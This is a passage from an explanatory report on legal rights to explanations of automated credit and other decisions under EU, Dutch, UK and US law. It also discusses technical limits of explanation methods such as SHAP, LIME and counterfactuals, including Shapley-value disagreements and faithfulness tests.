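The Court's remark about different data supports explanation by counterfactual, such as telling A that an income of $55,000 would have been enough. But the Court only said that such information could be appropriate. It also requires the company to show which data it used, and A wouldn't learn from the statement about income that the lender counted a missed payment. The lender would come closer to meeting the requirement by giving at least one counterfactual for each input that affected the decision.

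The word "actually" is more of a problem for explanation systems. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes paragraph 66 of the judgment, where the Court says that a person can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to produce a result such as a credit profile. A's faulty rule, which compared only income and debt, usually agreed with the lender's model, but the lender never applied that rule. Read literally, the judgment excludes the rule as an explanation, even though the rule scores well for behavioural faithfulness. A true counterfactual avoids this problem because it doesn't describe the procedure.

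It is less clear how closely an explanation must follow the model's steps. The lender can easily describe its three-input formula in words, but a model with 300 interacting inputs has no short description. The Court does not want every step, so it must accept some simplification, but it did not say how much. A cautious company has good reason to follow Rudin's advice and use an interpretable model, though it would still have to put the formula into ordinary language.

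The judgment gives less support to the view that an explanation should include a justification. According to the press release, the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. An applicant who missed a payment while in hospital could argue that they cannot challenge a decision without knowing why the lender counts missed payments, but the ruling does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

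Someone also has to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among the subjects of the case. When a company claims a trade secret, the court or regulator receives the protected information, which gives it one opportunity to check the explanation. But a company that claims no secrecy can send a clear but mistaken explanation, and nobody will examine it unless the customer complains.

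### Scores from another company

In December 2023, the Court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if the outcome mainly depends on it, even when a person takes the final decision, according to a summary in a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The ruling rejected the argument that credit agencies only supply a score and the bank makes the decision.

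The ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency that has the model. A lender that buys the agency's scores may have no right to query the model, but the agency can run it as often as it likes. Without the ruling, the agency might have had no duty to explain a score to an applicant, and the lender might have lacked the information to do so.

A company can still avoid this duty by having its staff make a real decision. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, the outcome no longer depends mainly on the score. The applicant may then have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, even if the score was the main reason for the decision against her.

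### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, even if the system only supports a human decision. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the organisation using the system must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to the Harvard group's question about the main factors. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

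Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which deals partly with remedies, so it is unclear whether the postponement covers it.

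The right would be weaker until then in any case. A lender that bought its scoring system would need the developer's documentation and guidance on interpreting the output, but the developer's duty to supply them has also been postponed.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a draft on how organisations should explain automated decisions under the GDPR. Comments closed in May, and the authority planned to publish the final version later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop on the draft.

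The Dutch data protection authority wants organisations to give two explanations of automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the first as a general account of the process, which people should usually receive before any decision. The second is specific to one person, who has to ask for it. It should include the personal data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor, and intermediate steps such as scores or categories.

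This is more than the Harvard group's three questions require. An explainer that can only submit cases and read the answers can estimate how much A's debts counted, but it can't discover the intermediate steps without access to the model or help from the developer. For a neural network, those steps would be thousands of unlabeled numbers, and someone would have to work out which of them mean anything to an applicant.

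The authority sorts models by how easily people can explain them, as PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports. Its example of an easy one predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

$$\text{price}=100{,}000+5{,}000\times\text{square metres}$$

An 80-square-metre house would cost 500,000 euros, and each extra metre would add 5,000. The model is easy to explain because equal changes in size have equal effects, a larger house always costs more, and few factors are involved. The lender's formula for A has the same properties. The 1980 scoring system lacks the second property, because its points for time at an address fell and then rose as that time increased.

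For more complicated models, the authority mentions SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, but doubts they are enough. It cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough, and says organisations may have to add other information. It is more pessimistic about models with many inputs whose effects are irregular and change direction, which no technique yet seems to explain sufficiently. An organisation should find out whether it can meet its duties before it uses such a model. If it cannot, it may have to choose another model or leave the decision to a person.

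This seems stricter than the CJEU's judgment, since a counterfactual can be true even if the model is opaque. But the authority has a point about irregular models. A lender's model might approve A at an income of $55,000 but refuse A at $56,000. The counterfactual that A would be approved at $55,000 would be true, but A would be wrong to conclude that any higher income would also be enough.

One of the authority's examples shows that a counterfactual can alert a person to possible discrimination even if he doesn't know the steps of the calculation. An automated system in Finland refused a man a loan. After he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or had Swedish as his mother tongue.

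Organisations cannot meet the duty by asking a language model to explain itself. PPC Land reports the authority's example of a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation supports the answer but does not describe how the system produced it. The authority also cites a 2024 paper which concluded that language models cannot explain themselves. If the final guidance keeps this position, a company that lets a language model reject job applicants without human involvement will need another source of explanations. The authority doubts that an adequate one exists for opaque models.

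The draft also covers wording. An Amsterdam court had found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for these explanations. The authority would not let a lender write that an applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". It prefers a plain statement that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most effect on the decision. That statement leaves out most of what the authority wants people to know, so the authority recommends giving a short explanation first, with further detail for anyone who wants it.

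### Two fines

Regulators have started to punish companies under these rules. In a case that Clyde & Co discuss, the Hamburg regulator fined a financial company that had automatically refused credit-card applications from customers with good credit ratings. When the customers asked why, the company did not adequately explain the decisions.

The Dutch authority's fine on Uber in August 2026 was much larger, at €825 million. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed.

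According to Mills & Reeve, the case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which bans significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, but requires safeguards even when an exception applies. The fine therefore gives little guidance on what makes an explanation adequate. Even if Uber had told each driver exactly how the system used their ratings, that alone would not have made the suspensions lawful.

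The United Kingdom relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also lets a company rely on its legitimate interests to justify automated decisions. The company must still tell people about the decisions and let them ask a human to review the result.

### California and Colorado

In two American states, duties that go beyond credit are due to take effect in January 2027. California's privacy regulations cover significant decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person can ask what logic the system followed, in enough detail to understand how it processed their information, and how the business used the result. The business does not have to disclose trade secrets.

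Colorado's law has been less settled. The AI Act that the state passed in 2024 would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision without being asked. They would also have had to say how far and in what way the AI system contributed, what kinds of data it used and where the data came from. The person affected could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The law was originally due to start in February 2026. The legislature moved the date to June 2026, and it is now January 2027.

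California's approach resembles the European one because it requires an explanation of how the system used a person's data. Colorado's 2024 text was closer to US credit law in requiring the principal reasons for a decision, but it also required an explanation of the machine's role. It would have suited A's problem well if the lender had named the missed payment, because A could then have corrected the record to show that the payment was someone else's. Neither state's text sets a numerical test of whether the stated reasons match the model.

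### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best suit these duties. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation of a single decision, given after the decision is made, but not the model's full rationale. The explanation must name every input that mattered and no others, stay stable between similar cases and be short. They give resistance to deliberate manipulation half the weight of the other requirements.

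They divided each method's marks (out of 5) by 5 and averaged them within three groups. The overall score is the average of the three groups. Applying their formula to their marks gives these results for four methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
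| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, but its lead over counterfactuals depends on stability. If DiCE had received SHAP's mark for stability, the two would have tied at 0.80. An unstable counterfactual can still be true, and showing A several at once would remove much of the instability, though it would make the explanation longer.

The ranking did not change when Sovrano and colleagues varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2 in either direction. This is only partly reassuring, because they did not vary the marks themselves. They also say that a high score does not prove compliance. A lender could use the highest-ranked method and still fail to satisfy the Dutch authority, which doubts that any of the methods in the table is sufficient.

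### Trust and the wish to appeal

In an experiment with 859 UK adults, explanations raised trust and made people less inclined to appeal, and companies might welcome both effects. The Dutch authority also expects good explanations to reduce unnecessary objections, because they help people judge whether their application has a realistic chance.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses two people. One has debts far too large for any loan, and the other is A, whose file contains someone else's missed payment. A faithful explanation would discourage the first from appealing and show A what to dispute. The faulty rule mentions only income and debt, so it might discourage both, and nobody would discover the mistake in A's file.

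Appeals are one of the main ways a lender or regulator learns that an explanation is wrong. If a convincing but unfaithful explanation makes people less likely to appeal, the error is less likely to be discovered. Without an explanation, some people might have appealed out of suspicion, and a few of them would have been right. Faithfulness therefore matters more if explanations discourage appeals than if people ignore them.

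A fall in complaints also does not show that explanations have improved, because many people don't know they can object. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in an automated decision. To find out whether explanations have improved, a regulator would have to test them against the model or reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

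## Whether matching a model's outputs shows how it computed them

A regulator can test an explanation by querying the model and checking whether its answers match those the explanation predicts. Matching answers can establish behavioural faithfulness, but they don't show that the model followed the steps the explanation describes, because different steps can lead to the same answers.

### Same scores, different steps

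Suppose two banks ask applicants whether they have taken a career break to look after children and whether they work in the care sector. Elm Bank's model takes off 3 points for the break and 2 for the job. Oak Bank's model first estimates the probability that the applicant is a woman, adding 60 per cent for the break and 40 per cent for the job, and then takes off 5 times that probability in points. An applicant who has taken a break but works in another sector loses 3 points at either bank.

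The two models give every possible applicant the same score, so nobody could tell them apart by submitting cases. The explanation "your career break lowered your score by 3 points" would pass any behavioural test at both banks. But Oak Bank marks people down for probably being women, which lawyers would call disparate treatment, while Elm Bank's rule looks more like a case of disparate impact. This difference now matters more in American credit law. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a 2026 rule removed the test based on a practice's effects from Regulation B but kept the ban on disparate treatment.

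An investigator could find Oak Bank's extra step in its code or design documents. If a neural network had learned the step from data, nobody would have written it down, so the investigator would have to look for it in the network's activations.

Separately trained models usually agree on most but not all cases. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP gave different attributions for each model in a case where they agreed. Both sets of attributions could be accurate, since the models may have reached the same answer in different ways.

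More accurate tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a behavioural test checks only the model's outputs. Even a perfect result would not show what steps produced them. Oh and Jin's argument about how a model relates to the world also applies to how an explanation relates to a model.

Many legal questions don't depend on the steps a model took to reach its output. Examples are whether an applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, and whether a lender's approval rates show a disparate impact. The steps matter when the legal question is what the decision-maker actually did. The CJEU requires companies to describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, and a court investigating disparate treatment wants to know whether sex was the ground for a decision.

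American credit notices fall somewhere in between. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official commentary on Regulation B, which requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender can meet this requirement without describing every step, but it has to know which inputs its model used, and that is hard to establish when two inputs carry the same information.

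### Two records of one missed payment

Suppose a lender gets reports from two credit agencies. The input *x*₁ is 1 if the first agency has recorded a missed payment and −1 if it hasn't, and *x*₂ is the same for the second agency. The agencies have always agreed, and half of the lender's past applicants had missed a payment, so each input averages 0. The lender's risk model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Applicant A has a missed payment on both records, so the model outputs 1.

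With two inputs, the Shapley value of *x*₁ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* is the average output when the inputs in *S* have A's values. Swapping 1 and 2 gives the formula for *x*₂. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the inputs outside *S*. Conditional Shapley values use only past applicants who share A's values for the inputs in *S*, so they respect the correlation. Interventional Shapley values draw the other inputs from all past applicants, as if each input could vary independently:

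$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

| Inputs set to A's values | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when *x*₂ alone has A's value. Every past applicant with a missed payment on the second record also had one on the first, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional method sets *x*₂ to 1 but draws *x*₁ from everyone, which gives an average of 0. The conditional values are therefore

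$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

and the interventional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The conditional method gives half the credit to an input the model never uses. It would give the same result for a model that output *x*₂, or the average of the two inputs, because all three models give the same output for every real applicant. The interventional method can distinguish them, but it has to run the model on applicants with a missed payment on one record and not on the other, and the data contain no such applicants. This is harmless for a model that outputs *x*₁. A complicated model may produce strange outputs for cases unlike any it was trained on, and those outputs would affect A's explanation.

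The difference could matter to A. Suppose the missed payment is a mistake that both agencies copied from the same source. An explanation that blames both records equally might lead A to correct the second one first, which would not change the score. The two records would then disagree, which had never happened before.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers see crediting such an input as an advantage, because the input carries information about the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost all uses, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management, because they say the interventional one relies on unrealistic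 cases and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further than Janzing and his colleagues and calls the conditional method fundamentally flawed when inputs are correlated.

The most sensible position seems to be that neither method is right in general and the choice should depend on the purpose, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues. A scientist studying which genes are involved in a blood cancer may prefer conditional values, an example that *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses. A lender that has to name the factors it actually scored has better reason to use interventional values.

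### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods can give different results even for a simple formula that everyone can read. LIME would recover the lender's formula for A, in which a missed payment has the largest weight. The Shapley values calculated earlier were equal for income and the missed payment. The nearest counterfactual was a change in income. All three results are correct because each describes a different property of the formula.

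Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

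The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs compared with seven for the defendants. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with patches of the image, but methods that worked with single pixels hardly agreed.

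In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and engineers. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This is more worrying than the disagreement itself. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as height and weight do, but people still need to know which one to use.

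*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Agreement would make explanations less confusing, but it wouldn't show that they were faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one stays the same when the lender retrains the model, and a complete one puts every input in order. If two inputs are interchangeable, some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the first, and others a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking that orders both inputs must therefore change between these runs, so it isn't stable.

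A preprint by independent researchers gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender trained the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP could rank income as the top factor in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. The preprint reports this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Its theorem concerns the ranking of factors for a whole model rather than the explanation for one applicant.

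SHAP may be describing each model correctly here, because the models differ. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP values from at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. A data scientist might find this useful, but it would be a poor basis for a credit notice, because the lender used one model to refuse A and the average doesn't describe any single model.

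### What an attribution cannot show

Attributions can also fail to predict what a model will do. Suppose A earns $50,000 and the reference applicant earns $60,000 but is otherwise identical. Here are three possible models, with A's other inputs held fixed and a passing score of 20:

| Income (thousands) | Score if it rises steadily | Score if it falls, then rises | Score if it stays flat, then rises |
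|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 60 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

All three models give A a score 10 points below the reference applicant's, so income's attribution is −10 in each. But an extra $5,000 of income would get A the loan under only one model, and under another it would lower A's score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which a scientific journal published in 2024. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference cases. Second, if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes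 that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to produce bends like those in the table, as ordinary neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour close to A's application. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether more income would raise A's score. Let sensitivity be the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity the chance of saying no when the answer is no, each for the model on which the person does worst. Then

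$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 50 per cent on both, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not prove that SHAP fails on the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and other methods on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded what each network did, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at nearby cases sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

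Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models such as the lender's three-input formula. A model's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes with each input, also correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. Anyone who can query the model can test a change directly instead of relying on an attribution. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. The test would never raise a false alarm and would detect a real response more than 90 per cent of the time, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of queries grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the test would not be practical for hundreds of inputs at once.

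Counterfactuals survive too, since each one reports the model's actual answer for a particular case.

### Tests that pick different winners

Researchers have developed tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and three of them are especially common. Suppose *s(x)* measures how strongly the model favours refusing an applicant, and an explanation names a set of facts *R* as the important ones. Comprehensiveness measures how far *s* falls when the tester removes those facts. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the tester removes everything else:

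$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x\text{ with only }R)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, rather confusingly, low sufficiency. The remaining test, infidelity, is for attributions. The tester makes a random change *I* to the inputs, uses the attributions *φ* to predict the effect, and compares this with the real effect:

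$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Testing whether a fact is enough on its own to produce an outcome can conflict with testing whether removing it changes the outcome, because facts can work together. If either of two facts is enough for a penalty and both are present, removing just one changes nothing. If the penalty needs both facts, removing either one prevents it, but neither is enough alone.

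Shanklin and colleagues built an example with four facts in which three different explanations of the same output rank first, depending on the test. The model's score is 20, and removing one fact at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Top two facts in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
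| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

In this example, the explanation that ranks facts 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of every single change, but those two facts alone would have done very little to make the model refuse.

Some researchers have become rather pessimistic about these tests. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which found that some of the tests were not reliable enough for real use. Shanklin and colleagues themselves consider faithfulness an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but somebody must first decide what that claim is. The tester therefore has to choose which cases to compare, what counts as a good result and how to combine the results. These choices should be justified by the explanation's form, its purpose and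 the rules that govern it.

They apply this to a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit notices. The method gives each factor a Shapley value relative to an approved applicant and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues think the law supports using an approved applicant who only just qualified as the comparison, since the notice should show where the refused applicant fell short.

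The law gives less guidance when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

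Shanklin and colleagues leave open which factors the notice should name. This seems right as a reading of the law, but it means a lender can currently choose the test as well as the explanation. A regulator that wants applicants to find mistakes in their files could reasonably give more weight to the effect of correcting a single factor.

A lender would also have to repeat its chosen tests after each retraining, because checking only accuracy could miss a decline in the quality of the explanations. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which human rights were at issue in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then trained another version with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. This version classified cases about as well as the original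 and was no fairer, but SHAP's explanations of it did worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. A version with a deliberately scrambled penalty had the same problem.

All three tests in the table use only the model's outputs, so none of them could distinguish Elm Bank from Oak Bank. They can show that an explanation is behaviourally unfaithful, but passing them does not show that it is computationally faithful.

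### When the lender chooses the explanation

Having several defensible explanations is fairly harmless when everyone wants the same thing. For example, a developer looking for a fault in a model can try them all. Bordt and colleagues argue that it is less harmless when the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposed interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. They think there is usually no single true reason for a complicated model's decision against which to judge an explanation. Someone therefore has to choose the method, its settings and the reference cases, and the bank normally makes those choices.

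The bank can avoid mentioning A's missed payment, which A might dispute, without lying. Suppose it compares A, who scored 15, with an applicant who just qualified with an income of $55,000, debts of $25,000 and one missed payment. The two differ only in income, so the Shapley values attribute the whole 5-point shortfall to it. Another applicant just qualified with an income of $50,000, debts of $30,000 and no missed payments. Compared with that person, A loses 10 points for the missed payment and gains 5 for lower debts. Both explanations are accurate and both use an approved applicant at the passing score, but only the second would lead A to check the payment record.

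Counterfactuals give the lender a similar choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard 20-input dataset of German loan applicants. The lender also designs the model, so it can influence the explanations without changing the explanation method. Researchers have shown that companies can also deliberately manipulate explanations to mislead.

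A human expert has some incentive to explain honestly to a person they expect to deal with again, but A may apply to this lender only once. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes in disputes of this kind. They also conclude that a society unwilling to give companies any such discretion would have to require interpretable or otherwise constrained models, as Rudin wants for high-stakes decisions.

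That conclusion is too strong for the simplest questions. The lender can choose which true counterfactual to give A, but it can't change which counterfactuals are true. If A's adviser asks whether the loan would have been approved without the missed payment, there is only one correct answer for that model. The argument applies much better to lists of main factors, where the lender chooses what "main" means.

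As a safeguard, a regulator could take the choice away from the lender by fixing the method, the reference cases and the number of reasons before anyone applies. The commentary on Regulation B currently requires no particular method. It gives two examples, one comparing the applicant with the average for all applicants and the other with the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. Making one of these compulsory would stop the lender from picking a convenient individual for A. But a fixed method would still suit some models better than others, and a lender that knew the method in advance could design its model with the resulting explanations in mind.

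Cryptography could help enforce such a rule. A lender could publish its model's digital fingerprint and attach to each explanation a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify a calculation without seeing the secret data. The proof would show that the lender had run the required method on the fingerprinted model and A's application. A second proof could show that the same model had produced the refusal. These proofs usually take much more computing than the calculation itself, and they don't improve the method. A lender could prove that it had correctly calculated a conditional Shapley value of one half for each of the two records, even though its model ignored one of them.

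Letting someone other than the lender query the model would probably be a more useful safeguard. A regulator or an adviser acting for A could then ask questions the lender would rather avoid, including what the model would decide without the missed payment. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this much access may as well test the decisions directly, which makes the lender's explanation redundant. Direct tests can answer the Harvard group's three questions, so this objection weakens the group's case less than it may appear to, although A would still need someone to put the answers into words.

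The examiner could never learn from queries alone that Oak Bank's model estimates whether applicants are women. To learn that, the examiner would need the right to inspect the model itself and, if it is a neural network, a reliable way to tell what its activations represent.

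## How explanation tools have performed on credit refusals

American lenders must already explain automated credit refusals. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, when lenders relied on loan officers and simple scorecards. Several companies now sell lenders software that identifies the reasons for a refusal, so credit provides some evidence of how well a separate explanation tool can meet a duty that lawmakers designed for people.

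### One duty for loan officers and scoring systems

Regulation B requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), treats people and scoring systems in much the same way. If a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If a scoring system decides, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

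Some lenders use both a credit score and a loan officer's review. An applicant who fails on the score receives reasons based on the score, and one who passes but fails the officer's review receives reasons based on the review. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both.

The reasons do not have to make sense to the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. The lender also cannot just pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's score at a credit agency, because it has to explain its own decision rather than the agency's score.

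### Two accepted comparisons

In both of the commentary's comparisons, the lender finds how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below an average. One comparison uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons for the refusal.

Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for payment history:

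| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | **20** | 22 | 2 |
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | **10** |

Income comes first when the applicant is compared with people who get the loan, and payment history comes first when the comparison is with everyone who applies. Both rankings are accurate, because the applicant's income is well below that of people who get the loan but close to that of most people who apply.

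The order matters little if the notice lists both factors. But a scorecard may have a dozen factors and a notice usually lists only four, so the choice of comparison can determine whether the notice mentions payment history.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of a scorecard but not of a neural network. Shapley values supply a substitute. If *s_i* is the applicant's points for factor *i* and *s̄_i* is the comparison group's average, then for a scorecard the Shapley value relative to that group, with inputs varied independently, is

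$$\phi_i=s_i-\bar{s}_i$$

This is the shortfall with a minus sign, so it is −20 for income in the first comparison. A tool based on Shapley values therefore extends the commentary's method to models without points. The commentary also accepts other methods that give results "substantially similar" to either of its own. A lender with a neural network can't directly check that similarity, because the network has no points from which to calculate the results of the commentary's methods.

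### The CFPB's circulars

In *Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB stated that a lender cannot defend an inadequate notice by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's objection, but it leaves lenders free to use an explanation tool if they can show that it is accurate.

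According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough if it isn't the real one. If a model refused someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

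The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them in June 2026. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the notice of withdrawal described the decision as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal removed no legal duties, because the circulars never created any, as the 2023 one acknowledged. The commentary still requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they used. NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how to keep using withdrawn guidance in lawsuits. But the agency no longer has a current statement that lenders must validate their explanation tools, and the 2022 circular did not explain how to do so.

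### Testing the tools on lending models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) developed a way to evaluate tools that explain credit refusals. The nonprofit research group FinRegLab ran the project with two Stanford business professors. At the time, the researchers knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in the context of consumer lending law.

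They used records from a national credit agency on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models had to predict serious trouble with card debt, or bankruptcy, within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Two complex ones, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, used all 652. On the 0-to-1 scale for ranking people who default above those who don't, the logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871. (The gap is larger than Rudin might expect, but none of the four was an additive model with curves.)

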